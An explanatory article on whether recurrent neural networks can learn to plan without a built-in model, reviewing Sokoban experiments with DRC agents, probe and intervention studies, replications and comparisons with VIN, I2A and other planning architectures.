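# Whether recurrence in neural networks is sufficient for planning and lookahead

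## What planning, lookahead and recurrence mean, and what is being claimed

A recurrent neural network feeds its earlier state back into its computation, so each output depends on the current input and on a memory of what the network computed before. Planning, loosely, means choosing an action based on the actions that will have to follow it. In a series of experiments that began in 2019, recurrent networks learned to solve puzzles that seem to require planning, although nobody had given them a model of the puzzle or a procedure for searching through moves. Researchers disagree about how far recurrence explains this, how much recurrence a network needs, and whether the networks plan at all. Much of the evidence comes from one game, Sokoban.

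Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls, floor, boxes and target squares. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and stepping into a box pushes it one square onward if the square beyond is free. The level is solved when every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Most of the experiments use ten-by-ten boards with a wall around the edge, which leaves an eight-by-eight playing area with four boxes and four targets. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

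The position below is smaller than those in the experiments but has the same trap. The player is @, the boxes are 1 and 2, x is a target and # is a wall.

```
#######
# 2  x#
#    1#
#    @#
#    x#
#######
```

Both boxes are against walls. To push a box away from a wall, the player would have to stand inside the wall, so box 1 can only move up and down the right-hand column, and box 2 can only move along the top row. Pushing box 1 up one square puts it on the corner target but makes the level unsolvable, because a box in a corner can never move again and the top row has no other target for box 2. Pushing box 2 into the corner first also fails, because the player can then no longer get above box 1 to push it down. The player can solve the level in fifteen moves by walking around box 1 into the corner, pushing it down two squares, walking to the far left of the top row and pushing box 2 right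 three squares.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that lost 0.1 points for every step and gained 1 point for a box on a target and 10 for a finished level, with a limit of 120 steps. Under this scoring, the tempting first move scores 0.9 immediately but leads to a final total of −11, while the fifteen-move solution ends at 10.5. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a trained recurrent agent that sometimes fell into such traps and made a level unsolvable, but solved the same level when the experimenters gave it extra thinking time.

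### What counts as planning

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. "Box 1 down two, then box 2 right three" is a plan in outline, and a network has that plan if it represents those moves before making any of them. Search also requires generating several candidate plans, whole or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the best. In the position above, a searching agent would also represent the push into the corner and reject it because of what happens to box 2. Lookahead, the loosest of these terms, means using information about future states or moves to choose the present move, whether or not the agent compares alternatives. An agent that walks round box 1 only because its activations represent that box 2 will need the corner is looking ahead, even though it has no complete plan and compares no alternatives.

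An agent can also find the right first move without looking ahead, by applying a rule such as "keep a corner target free while another box sits on the same wall" to the current board. With enough such rules, its play would look like foresight in many of the game's levels, so what an experiment can show depends on how planning is defined.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), the paper that started the Sokoban work, defines planning by its effects. Guez, Mirza and colleagues note that many textbook definitions require explicit deliberation with a model of the environment. They object that a network trained to copy a planner almost perfectly would fail such a definition while showing the same foresight. They therefore take what they call a behaviourist approach and look for three properties. A planner should cope with new arrangements of a puzzle, since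 there are far too many to memorise. It should learn from fairly little data, because intuitively the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every chess position. It should also do better when it has more time to think. They test this last property by adding steps in which the agent sees the same observation again and its chosen action is not carried out. Later work calls these thinking steps.

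Each of these can have another cause. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Pacing Outside the Box*, a reader asked what evidence showed that the network used the extra time to plan, when it might be extracting more complex features from the current board, as a deeper feedforward network would. (A feedforward network passes its signal once through a fixed number of layers and keeps no state between inputs.) Solve rates alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

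In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say an agent plans if it internally forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. This definition covers planning when the agent chooses an action, not algorithms that use a model only during training. Unlike older definitions, it does not require an explicit world model, and the agent may predict consequences by any method.

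The definition in Taufeeque and colleagues is narrower and more formal. They speak of a *causally represented plan*. Let zₜ be the network's internal state at time t, sₖ a hypothetical board at some later time k, and m a simple model such as a logistic regression. The network causally represents its plan under two conditions:

- m can read the agent's later actions out of its present state with sufficient accuracy, so that on average aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ);
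- when an experimenter changes zₜ so that m reads out a different plan, the agent's later actions change to match.

These conditions don't require a network to consider alternatives or evaluate plans. A network that computed a single route and followed it, without searching, would have a plan by this definition. It would not meet the standard of Bush and colleagues, who require evidence that the agent rejects or improves bad plans.

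### Kinds of recurrence

A recurrent network has an update rule of the form

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the observation at time t, hₜ is the hidden state (the network's memory, a long list of numbers), and f is a function with the same weights at every step. The network computes its action from hₜ. A feedforward network has only aₜ = F(xₜ), and when it faces the same board twice it computes the same thing twice.

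In the rule above, t counts steps in the environment, such as moves in a game or words in a text. Recurrence across these steps is called temporal recurrence, and it lets an agent work on a plan over several moves. A network can also apply the same layers several times to a single input before it answers, which is called depth recurrence, or looping. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) writes the general form as n₀(rᵏ(nᵢ(x))), where nᵢ is an input layer, r is a block applied k times, and n₀ is an output layer. Looping adds computation without adding weights, but by itself it doesn't carry information over to the next move.

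The agent of Guez and colleagues, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, has both kinds. Its update is

sₜ = f(f(… f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ) …, iₜ), iₜ)

with f applied N times to the same encoded observation iₜ, starting from the state that the previous move left behind. Each application is an internal tick. The function f is itself a stack of D layers, and DRC(D,N) denotes the whole, so DRC(3,3) passes through nine layers in sequence for every move.

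*HRM-Agent*, a 2025 study of navigation, separates recurrence within a move from recurrence across moves. Its agent moves one square at a time towards a distant goal and runs an inner loop before each move. The loop starts from the previous move's latent state in the "Carry Z" variant, but not in "Reset Z". *HRM-Agent* reports that the loop converged faster with the carried state, and that the state changed more during the loop when the environment had changed, as one would expect if the state held a path to the goal. But any slowly changing summary of the maze would probably behave in much the same way, so these results don't establish that the agent stores a plan.

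Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, used "internal feedback" for cycles in a network's wiring and "external feedback" for the effect of an action on the environment, and so on the next input. Every agent has external feedback, including a feedforward one. In Sokoban, this feedback carries little information about the agent's earlier reasoning, because the board shows where the boxes are but not which routes the agent has ruled out. It carries much more for a language model, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so intermediate reasoning steps remain available. Ghugare and colleagues mention school mathematics problems that language models fail in a single forward pass but solve when they write out a chain of thought. The conjecture is about internal feedback, but any comparison of recurrent and feedforward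 systems has to account for external feedback too.

### Model-free training, probes and interventions

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, according to the rewards those actions bring. A model-based agent such as MuZero also has a model of its environment and runs a planning algorithm on it, in MuZero's case a tree search over possible continuations. Model-free training omits both. Guez and colleagues' network outputs a probability π for each action and an estimate v of the total reward still to come. Training moves the weights in the direction (gₜ − vₜ)∇log π(aₜ), where gₜ is an estimate of the return based on the rewards that followed. The action becomes more likely if play went better than v predicted, and less likely if it went worse. No term in this rule refers to a future board. "Model-free" therefore describes what the designers supplied,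 and the network may still learn a model or a planning algorithm of its own. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found weights in a model-free Sokoban agent that encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game.

Researchers train probes on a network's activations to find out what it represents. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, which computes a score wₖ·g from the activations g for each possible answer k and picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. With five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never) and 32 activations per square, the probe has 160 adjustable numbers, too few to work out much Sokoban on its own. As a check, they trained the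 same kind of probe on the raw board. If that probe did as well, the first probe's success would not be evidence that the network had computed the information. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it.

Interventions test for use. The experimenter edits the activations until the probe reads something else, then watches whether behaviour follows. In the small position above, suppose a probe reads "down" at box 1. One would change the reading to "up" and see whether the agent now pushes the box into the corner. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest edit that lifts a probe's score to a chosen level α,

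h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

where h is the vector of activations and p the probe's weights, and they count how often the agent's action changes accordingly. The strength needs care. If α is too low nothing happens, and if it is too high the agent starts to act at random. A failed intervention is also hard to read, since an edit at one square leaves the old plan standing in the activations for all the others.

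### The conjecture

The conjecture is that a small amount of internal feedback is enough for a network to learn to plan through ordinary training, without a built-in model or search procedure.

A network is sufficient for planning *in principle* if some setting of its weights would make it plan, and sufficient *in practice* if ordinary training finds such a setting. The claim in principle is old and fairly easy to make. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Deep Learning*, holds that recurrent networks can in principle implement any program that runs on a computer, and planning algorithms are programs. But on a board of fixed size, this claim does little to distinguish recurrent networks from feedforward ones. There are finitely many positions, and a big enough feedforward network could store a correct move for each. That network would play perfectly without planning, as Bush and colleagues define it.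 Guez and colleagues also grant that deep feedforward networks should in principle support iterative procedures within a single move. The difference in principle starts to matter when problems can grow without limit.

The practical reading is the substantive one, and history gives reason for caution about it. The recurrent networks of the 1980s, as Schmidhuber recalls, failed in practice at problems that needed many successive stages of computation. In 1991 his student Sepp Hochreiter showed why: the error signals that training sends back through a network tend to shrink toward zero or grow out of control as the number of stages rises. That analysis led to the long short-term memory, or LSTM, a recurrent unit whose gates control what it keeps and what it forgets. Earlier recurrent networks had the same theoretical powers, but could not be trained to use them. A claim that recurrence is sufficient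 in practice therefore depends on the kind of task, the amount of data and the training method. It should also make clear whether the network is expected to learn lookahead, planning or search, since a network may learn to look ahead without forming a plan, or to form a plan without searching.

Whether recurrence is necessary is a separate question from whether it is sufficient. Schmidhuber calls feedforward networks fundamentally insufficient for general intelligence, which implies that recurrence is necessary for it. A feedforward network that planned well would weaken that claim but would not show whether recurrence is sufficient for planning. A recurrent network that trained normally and still failed to plan would count against sufficiency in practice, though a defender could always reply that the network was too small or had seen too few levels.

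"Small amount", or "minimal", can mean at least three things: a single recurrent layer, a single tick per move, or recurrence with no special structure for planning, however large the network is. DRC(1,1) has one layer and one tick, which makes it a standard convolutional LSTM, an LSTM whose memory is a grid and which applies the same local operation at every square. DRC(3,3) is minimal only in the third sense. It has no tree search or simulator in its design, but it has three layers, three ticks and about 1.3 million weights.

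Ghugare and colleagues use the word in yet another way, for a recurrent block with as few parts as possible. They began from the LSTM and a related unit and removed components for as long as the effects they were studying survived. The block takes an input x and a state cᵢ, starting from c₀ = 0, and computes

fᵢ = σ(FORGET[x, tanh cᵢ])
Iᵢ = tanh(INPUT[x, tanh cᵢ])
cᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ ⊙ cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) ⊙ Iᵢ

where FORGET and INPUT are two linear layers, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and a fresh computation. This is depth recurrence reduced to very little, and Ghugare and colleagues claim for it better performance and better generalisation to longer tasks, which is a more modest thing to claim than planning.

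### Where the idea came from, and its rivals

As early as June 1990, Schmidhuber's *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments* described a learning system of recurrent networks and investigated using it to plan future action sequences. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber cites his technical report *Making the World Differentiable*, also from 1990, for showing how a recurrent model and controller can be used together for look-ahead planning. The model network learns to predict what the controller's actions will lead to, and the controller learns to use the model to select action sequences with high predicted reward. For difficult environments, Schmidhuber recommends running the networks for two or three iterations per environment step, a forerunner of the internal tick.

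These systems are precursors of the conjecture but not instances of it, because their world model was a separate network with its own training objective, and the conjecture does without such built-in parts. The experiments were also small. One controller learned to act as a flip-flop, a one-bit memory, within a million time steps in 20 of 30 runs. Another learned to balance a pole on a cart. The average time to failure was about 25 steps before learning, and some later trials lasted more than 1,000. The best pole-balancing results came when the experimenters supplied a perfect model by hand.

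By the late 2010s, some designers had taken a middle way, structuring a network like a planning algorithm (a search tree, a forward simulation, a dynamic programme) and leaving model-free training to fill in the details. Guez and colleagues removed this structure too. Citing Schmidhuber's report among their precedents, they tested whether planning can arise when the network has "no special inductive bias toward planning", an inductive bias being any feature of a design that favours some solutions over others. They go no further than this no-special-structure form of the conjecture. They describe their networks as high-capacity, and add that recurrence alone was not enough in their experiments, because a version with a flat memory instead of a grid did poorly.

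Bush and colleagues later concluded, from one DRC agent in Sokoban, that model-free agents can learn to plan. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that recurrent agents in a foraging world returned to known places and explored where they were uncertain, and presents this as planning-like behaviour that emerged without a world model. This claim is about behaviour and has the weakness of such claims. The stronger thesis, that one layer or one tick is enough, is a natural extension of all this work, but none of these authors asserts it as a general rule.

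Three other views compete with the conjecture. The first is that planning needs either an explicit model and search procedure or a network built to mirror one. The second is that a feedforward network with enough layers can also plan, which would make recurrence convenient but unnecessary. The third is that only the number of serial computing steps matters, whether they come from loops, layers or written-out reasoning. The formal support for this third view is a proof by Ghugare and colleagues that, on some tasks, policies with less computing time do arbitrarily worse than policies with more.

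## The case that general-purpose recurrence is enough

Guez and colleagues hypothesized that a large, flexible recurrent network, trained on reward alone, could find its own approximate planning procedure and adapt it to the game.

Sokoban has far too many positions for a network to learn the right move for each one separately. A procedure that works out the move from the position is much more compact, because the same few checks, such as whether the player can get behind a box and whether the box will be stuck afterwards, apply at every square and after every push. A recurrent network suits such a procedure because it applies the same weights repeatedly and keeps its intermediate results. Training favours whatever earns reward, and memorised moves earn little across hundreds of thousands of different levels. This doesn't guarantee that training will find the procedure, so the case depends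 on experiments.

### The network, step by step

The agent receives the board as an 80×80-pixel image, with 8×8 pixels for each square. Two convolutional layers turn this image into a 10×10 grid with 32 numbers at each position, called the encoded observation iₜ. A convolutional layer computes the values at each position from a small neighbourhood around it, using the same weights everywhere.

The grid then goes to the recurrent part, whose basic unit is the ConvLSTM. Each ConvLSTM layer keeps two grids of the same size as iₜ: a memory c and an output h. For layer d at tick n, the update is

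```
z       = [ iₜ , h(d−1, n) , h(d, n−1) ]
forget  = σ(W_f ∗ z + b_f)
input   = σ(W_i ∗ z + b_i)
output  = σ(W_o ∗ z + b_o)
c(d, n) = forget ⊙ c(d, n−1) + input ⊙ tanh(W_c ∗ z + b_c)
h(d, n) = output ⊙ tanh(c(d, n))
```

where ∗ is a convolution over a three-by-three neighbourhood and σ and ⊙ have the same meaning as before. The layer gathers the observation, the output of the layer below and its own previous output into z. From z it computes, for every number in its memory, how much of the old value to keep (the forget gate), how much of a new value to write (the input gate) and how much of the result to pass on (the output gate).

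The stack f from the first section consists of D of these layers, each with its own weights. The network applies this stack N times for every move. The state s consists of the c and h grids of all D layers. In DRC(3,3), s contains 19,200 numbers, which carry over from one move to the next.

The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous tick: h(0, n) = h(D, n−1). Guez and colleagues call this the top-down connection. It feeds the results of each full pass into the start of the next one.

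Convolutions move information slowly, by one square per layer in any direction, including diagonally. In the small position in the first section, box 2 stands three columns and one row from box 1. Information about box 2 therefore needs three layers to reach box 1's place in the grid, which takes DRC(3,3) one tick and DRC(1,1) three moves, if convolutions in the recurrent layers are the only route. Pool-and-inject adds a faster one. After each tick, the network takes the maximum and the mean of each of a layer's 32 channels over the whole board, passes these 64 numbers through a linear layer, and copies the result to every square as an extra input for the next tick:

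```
m(d, n) = [ max of h(d, n) over the board , mean of h(d, n) over the board ]
p(d, n) = W_p · m(d, n), copied to every square
```

Every square thus receives a summary of the whole board, though the summary doesn't record where anything is.

After the last tick, the network combines the top layer's output with the encoded observation, flattens the grid into a list and passes it through a layer of 256 units. It uses that layer's output to compute the probability of each action and v, its estimate of future reward.

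Guez and colleagues regard several of these parts as optional. Without pool-and-inject, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same final score. Without the top-down connection, results varied more between runs and ended slightly lower. A simpler gated layer with half the weights and no separate memory c performed almost as well as the ConvLSTM, but a layer with no gates was unstable. None of the parts generates moves, predicts boards or compares outcomes. But the memory has exactly one position for each square of the board, which gives the network considerable information about the structure of the problem.

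### Training

The training algorithm is IMPALA, an actor-critic method. The actor is the part of the network that chooses actions, and the critic is the part that computes v. The weight update is the one from the first section, with an estimated return gₜ that combines the rewards of the next several steps with the critic's estimate of the return after them. Two hundred copies of the agent play at once, sometimes with slightly outdated weights, which IMPALA corrects for using a method called V-trace.

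Two of the settings matter for planning. The first is the discount factor of 0.97, which reduces a reward 30 steps away to about 40% of its value. Taufeeque and colleagues give 30 steps as the median solution length for the unfiltered training levels. At that distance, the 10 points for finishing a level are worth about 4 at the start. That is still well above the single point for putting one box on a target, so an agent does worse if it takes that point in a way that makes the level unsolvable. The second setting is the number of moves through which training sends error signals back, which is 20. In DRC(3,3), training can therefore use an outcome to adjust computations from up to 60 ticks earlier, so it could reward work on a plan before the plan has any visible effect.

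Guez and colleagues list a penalty of 0.01 points per step, whereas the 0.1 in the first section comes from Taufeeque and colleagues. Over a full episode of 120 steps, the penalty adds up to 1.2 points under the original figure and 12 under the other, so the original discourages delay much less.

### The Boxoban levels

The levels, publicly known as Boxoban, come in three grades of difficulty. *boxoban levels* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2018) lists 900,000 unfiltered levels for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The medium set has 450,000 training and 50,000 validation levels, and the hard set has 3,332 levels in all. A random generator produced the unfiltered levels, and trained agents filtered the levels for the other two sets.

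For the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) but reset its state at every move. This agent solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then tested it on a separate collection of medium levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts.

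A network with one layer, one tick and no memory can solve 95% of unfiltered levels, so a high score on them in the main results is weak evidence of planning. The medium levels are a better test, but they include only levels that a memoryless agent failed, which may favour networks with memory over those without it.

### Comparison with other networks

Guez and colleagues trained seven kinds of network on the unfiltered levels and tested them on levels not used in training. In the table, a ResNet is a deep feedforward network with shortcut connections around its layers, and a CNN is a plain convolutional network. The flat LSTM has the same three layers and three ticks as the DRC but keeps its memory as a list instead of a grid.

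| Network | Design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | recurrent, grid memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | feedforward | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | feedforward | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | simulates continuations with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | recurrent, flat memory | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | layers form a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | layers imitate dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

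The networks with built-in planning structure all performed worse than the plain feedforward ones. This is the paper's best evidence against the view that planning needs such structure, although the comparison has weaknesses. I2A's originally reported result of 90% used a model trained in advance and freshly generated levels, but in the rerun I2A had to learn its model during play. VIN is also tiny, with about 62,500 weights. Careless tuning is a less likely explanation, since Guez and colleagues tried 102 combinations of settings for VIN on Sokoban and averaged the five best runs.

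The DRC's final lead over the feedforward networks is small in percentage points, though the ResNet failed four times as often as the DRC. The difference in learning speed is much larger. After 20 million steps, the DRC solved 80% of test levels and the best feedforward network solved 25%. Too few layers per move does not obviously explain the ResNet's slower start, because it had about 27 convolutional layers in sequence, three times the nine layer passes that DRC(3,3) makes per move.

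All these tests use new levels, and the results support the first of the paper's three behavioural marks, that a planner should cope with new arrangements of a puzzle. The DRC also performed nearly as well when the levels had more boxes than in training. But the feedforward networks coped with new levels too, as did the memoryless agent that filtered the medium set. An agent that solves new levels can't have memorised them, but it may be applying a good set of rules to the current board rather than planning.

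Harder levels leave less room for such rules. The best results within two billion steps were 95% on the medium set and 80% on the hard set. The 80% came from DRC(9,1), which stacks nine layers instead of repeating three and took less than 48 minutes to work through the hard levels. A tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) needed ten hours but solved 94% of them, so explicit search still found solutions that the network missed.

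In a second domain, the agent had to cross a 32-by-32 grid full of obstacles to reach a goal. VIN was designed for this type of problem.

| Network | Solved after 1 million steps | Solved after 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 30% | 99% |
| VIN | 80% | 97% |
| CNN | 3% | 90% |

Here the built-in structure gave VIN a large early advantage, but the general network finished two points ahead. Structure that fits the problem can evidently greatly reduce the experience a network needs, even if it isn't necessary for a good final result.

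Guez and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned on Sokoban and changed only the encoder for other games. In Boxworld, where the agent must open coloured boxes in the right order and can use each key only once, the DRC solved about 80% of levels after 200 million steps and the best ResNet about 50%, although several methods ended near 100%. On five Atari games chosen for their "planning flavor", the DRC set the best published score on three. But it clearly outperformed the flat LSTM on only two of the five, and Guez and colleagues call for further study of when the design helps on Atari.

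### Learning from few levels

The second behavioural mark is learning from limited data. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 different unfiltered levels and measured the generalisation gap, which is the share of training levels solved minus the share of test levels solved. With 10,000 levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) also generalised better at the other two sizes, and the difference between the two networks' gaps grew as the number of training levels fell.

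DRC(3,3) overfitted less than the smaller network, even though it has about 300,000 more weights and does about three times as much computation per move. One would expect the opposite if the larger network simply had more room to memorise. The same pattern appeared in Boxworld, and again in Sokoban when Guez and colleagues trained both networks to imitate an expert instead of learning from reward. This fits the idea that the larger network had learned a procedure, which carries over to new levels, while the smaller one depended more on features of particular levels.

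Networks trained on only 1,000 levels also did worse on those same levels than networks trained on a larger set. Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration, arguing that a large set contains some easy levels that an agent can solve first before progressing to harder ones.

In these experiments, "limited data" means a small number of different levels, which the agent could replay as often as training allowed. The agents still make hundreds of millions of moves, far more than a person would need to learn Sokoban from 10,000 levels. The experiment also compares two recurrent networks. It shows a benefit from more layers and ticks, but without a feedforward network trained on the same few levels, it can't show how much of that benefit depends on recurrence.

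### The effect of thinking time

For the third mark, making use of extra time, Guez and colleagues tested networks trained on unfiltered levels with 5,000 medium ones. They added up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level, without further training. The share of levels solved rose by about 5% for the DRC networks, averaged over five of them, but did not rise for a flat LSTM.

This is the paper's result most specific to recurrence, because a feedforward network could gain nothing from standing still. The improvement is also hard to explain by memorised moves, because the best move in a position doesn't depend on how long the agent has looked at it. But the result doesn't rule out the possibility, raised in the first section, that the network may only be extracting more features from the present board, especially as the recurrent state starts each level empty. Bush and colleagues later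 found that the plan they could read from a DRC agent improved in all of its layers during thinking steps, which favours the planning explanation.

Without the ten extra steps, the agent could still solve most of the levels that it could solve with them. This could be because it plans quickly, because it does much of its planning while it moves, or because many levels need little planning, and the solve rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

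### How far the claim goes

Guez and colleagues conclude that their agent has "many of the characteristics" of a planner, and that the networks probably learn an algorithm for approximate planning. They infer this from the agent's behaviour. They did not look for a plan inside the network, and they do not claim to have found a model of the game or a procedure for comparing alternatives there. Taufeeque and colleagues object that Guez and colleagues do not specify precisely what they mean when they claim that the DRC plans internally. Guez and colleagues do not extend the claim to every recurrent network, and they leave open whether the approach would work in environments of real-world complexity.

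Other researchers doubt that the design is general-purpose. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) describes the DRC as a special architecture intended to help with planning, and attributes its lead in Sokoban to a "well-suited prior for the game". The agent in *Thinker* learns a model of the game and tries 19 imagined steps in it before each real move. It solved 88% of levels after 20 million steps of play, compared with the DRC's published 80%, and 95% after 50 million, compared with 93%. So an agent with a model can learn from less play than the DRC, but it uses far more computation per move.

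### Replication and a missing control

The main result held up when Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the networks in 2024, and their DRC(3,3) and ResNet learning curves agreed with the originals. After one billion steps, their chosen DRC(3,3) solved 99.2% of unfiltered test levels and their ResNet solved 95.4%. After two billion, the gap was smaller, at 99.3% against 97.9%. It stayed wide on medium levels, which neither network had trained on, at 70.4% against 50.0% after one billion steps and 76.6% against 59.4% after two billion. They also found the same benefit from thinking time, with a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps and a slight decline beyond sixteen.

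The DRC(1,1) learning curve did not replicate. In the new runs, the network's performance swung widely during training and differed widely between runs, and Taufeeque and colleagues left the problem for later work. DRC(1,1) is the closest network in the 2019 paper to truly minimal recurrence, so the failure matters more for the conjecture than for the paper's own conclusions. It is uncertain how reliably ordinary training works on such a small recurrent network.

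DRC(3,3) was also difficult to replicate. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the version Chung and colleagues trained learned considerably more slowly than the published one and reached a lower peak performance. Evidently, even "ordinary training" requires a good deal of careful engineering.

Taufeeque and colleagues also corrected the published network sizes. The original researchers confirmed to them that some of the numbers were typographical errors.

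| Network | Weights as printed in 2019 | Weights in the 2024 replication |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2,042,376 | 1,285,125 |
| DRC(1,1) | 1,752,456 | 987,525 |
| ResNet | 52,584,982 | 3,068,421 |

The DRC beat a feedforward network that was 26 times its size by the printed figures, but only about 2.4 times its size by the corrected ones, which makes the result much less impressive. By the corrected counts, each of the DRC's three recurrent layers adds 148,800 weights. Together they have about 446,000, only roughly a third of the network. Most of the remaining weights connect the flattened grid to the 256 units before the output.

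The 2019 comparisons also can't show that recurrence alone gave the DRC its lead, because the DRC differs from the ResNet in its gates, pooling and layout too. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They built Sokoban agents from ConvLSTM units inspired by the DRC, with a single pass through the layers per move, and trained one version that carried its state between moves and one that did not. They varied the number of layers, the number of units side by side in each layer and the width of the units, while keeping the computation per move about the same.

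The best agents with carried state earned more reward than the best without it at all three computing budgets. At the smallest budget, the recurrent agents performed best with four layers, whereas the memoryless ones needed eight and still did much worse. A ConvLSTM's memory components are of little use to an agent without carried state, which could exaggerate the difference. Anokhin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a simpler convolutional unit, adding only a connection that fed the final output from the previous move into the first layer. The recurrent version again needed fewer layers to perform best. The exact numbers of layers may not carry over to other settings, since the experiment used three training runs per configuration and a limited range of sizes. But it isolates carried state from the rest of the DRC's design far better than the 2019 comparison did, and it supports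 the claim that recurrence itself improves performance in Sokoban.

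## The case that planning needs a built-in model or search procedure

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* defines planning as any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. Under this definition, a network without a model doesn't plan, no matter how well it plays. Guez and colleagues rejected this definition in favour of a behavioural one.

A built-in model has practical advantages. An agent that knows what each action does can work out how to reach a new goal without further experience, whereas a policy trained on one reward may be useless for another. A hand-written planning algorithm also supplies from the start several skills that an agent would otherwise have to learn at once from reward alone. Chung and colleagues list four: searching for new plans, evaluating each one, summarising how they compare and executing the best.

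Yann LeCun made a prominent case for explicit models in his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In his design, a world model would predict the outcome of a sequence of actions, a cost module would score that outcome, and the agent would search for the sequence with the lowest cost before acting. Planning would therefore be an optimisation that the agent runs again for each decision. LeCun also expected a reactive policy to take over tasks that the agent had planned often enough.

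An explicit plan is also easier for people to read. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a second network to predict the next five actions of several Sokoban agents. For MuZero, which searches over a learned model, the predictor got all five right 40% of the time from the current board and action alone, and 87% of the time when it was also given the line of play that the search had visited most. Access to the DRC's hidden state improved predictions only moderately, about as much as access to the last convolutional layer of an agent that was not thought to plan. The DRC's hidden state may still have contained a plan in a form that the predictor could not easily decode.

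### Value iteration written as a network

Researchers have built planning into networks to very different degrees. The Value Iteration Network, or VIN, has no separate model or search program, but its layers copy the steps of value iteration, a classic planning algorithm. Value iteration estimates the best total reward obtainable from every state s, and improves all the estimates repeatedly:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Vₖ(s′) ]

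Here R(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and γ is the discount factor. In a corridor where entering the goal earns 1 point and γ is 0.9, the first update gives the square beside the goal a value of 1, the second gives the next square 0.9, and the third gives the one after that 0.81. Values spread by one square per update, so a goal 30 moves away needs 30 updates. The agent can then reach it by always stepping to the neighbour with the highest value.

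On a grid, a move leads only to nearby squares, and the same rules apply everywhere. The sum over s′ is therefore a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood with the same weights at every position, which is exactly what a convolution computes. In the version that Guez and colleagues tested, the network computes

```
R   = W_reward ∗ I
Q_a = W_a ∗ [ R , V ]      for each abstract action a
V   = max over a of Q_a
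```

where I is the encoded board. It repeats the last two lines a fixed number of times. Model-free training sets all the weights, so nobody tells the network where the walls are or what a move does.

VIN applies the same weights repeatedly to one input, so it is a looped network in the sense of the first section. Its designers fixed more of what the loop computes than the DRC's designers did. Since both networks are recurrent, comparing them tests the value of a specialised loop over a general one.

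The specialised loop suits the gridworld well. The player's square is the whole state, so one value per square is enough, and Guez and colleagues let the network read out the values at the player's position. This explains why VIN clearly led the DRC early in training, before the DRC overtook it. Guez and colleagues mention that Lee and colleagues (2018) found similar results comparing VIN with a less specialised network on other path-planning tasks.

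In Sokoban the state also includes the positions of the boxes. An empty eight-by-eight playing area has 64 squares but about 38 million possible arrangements of one player and four identical boxes, so a grid with one value per square can't hold a separate value for each state. Guez and colleagues added an encoder and a learned attention mask to VIN to address this, but it still solved only 56% of levels after a billion steps. This failure is good evidence against VIN's particular structure, but much weaker evidence against built-in planning in general.

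### Rollouts and trees

The Imagination-Augmented Agent, or I2A, has a forward model, a network that takes the current image and an action and predicts the next image and reward. Before each action, the agent simulates one continuation, or rollout, for each possible first action. A learned policy chooses the later actions in each rollout. The agent then chooses its actual action using the rollouts and the output of an ordinary model-free network. In the rerun by Guez and colleagues, rollouts were 15 steps long, which makes 75 simulated steps per actual action for Sokoban's five actions (four moves and standing still). The designers fixed the number and length of the rollouts, and training determined how the agent used them.

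When the number of boxes rose from the four used in training to seven, I2A's performance fell by 34% in its original results, compared with 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1). A model of the rules should help most when the rules stay the same and the puzzles change, but I2A's model was itself a network trained on four-box levels, and its errors may have grown on more crowded boards.

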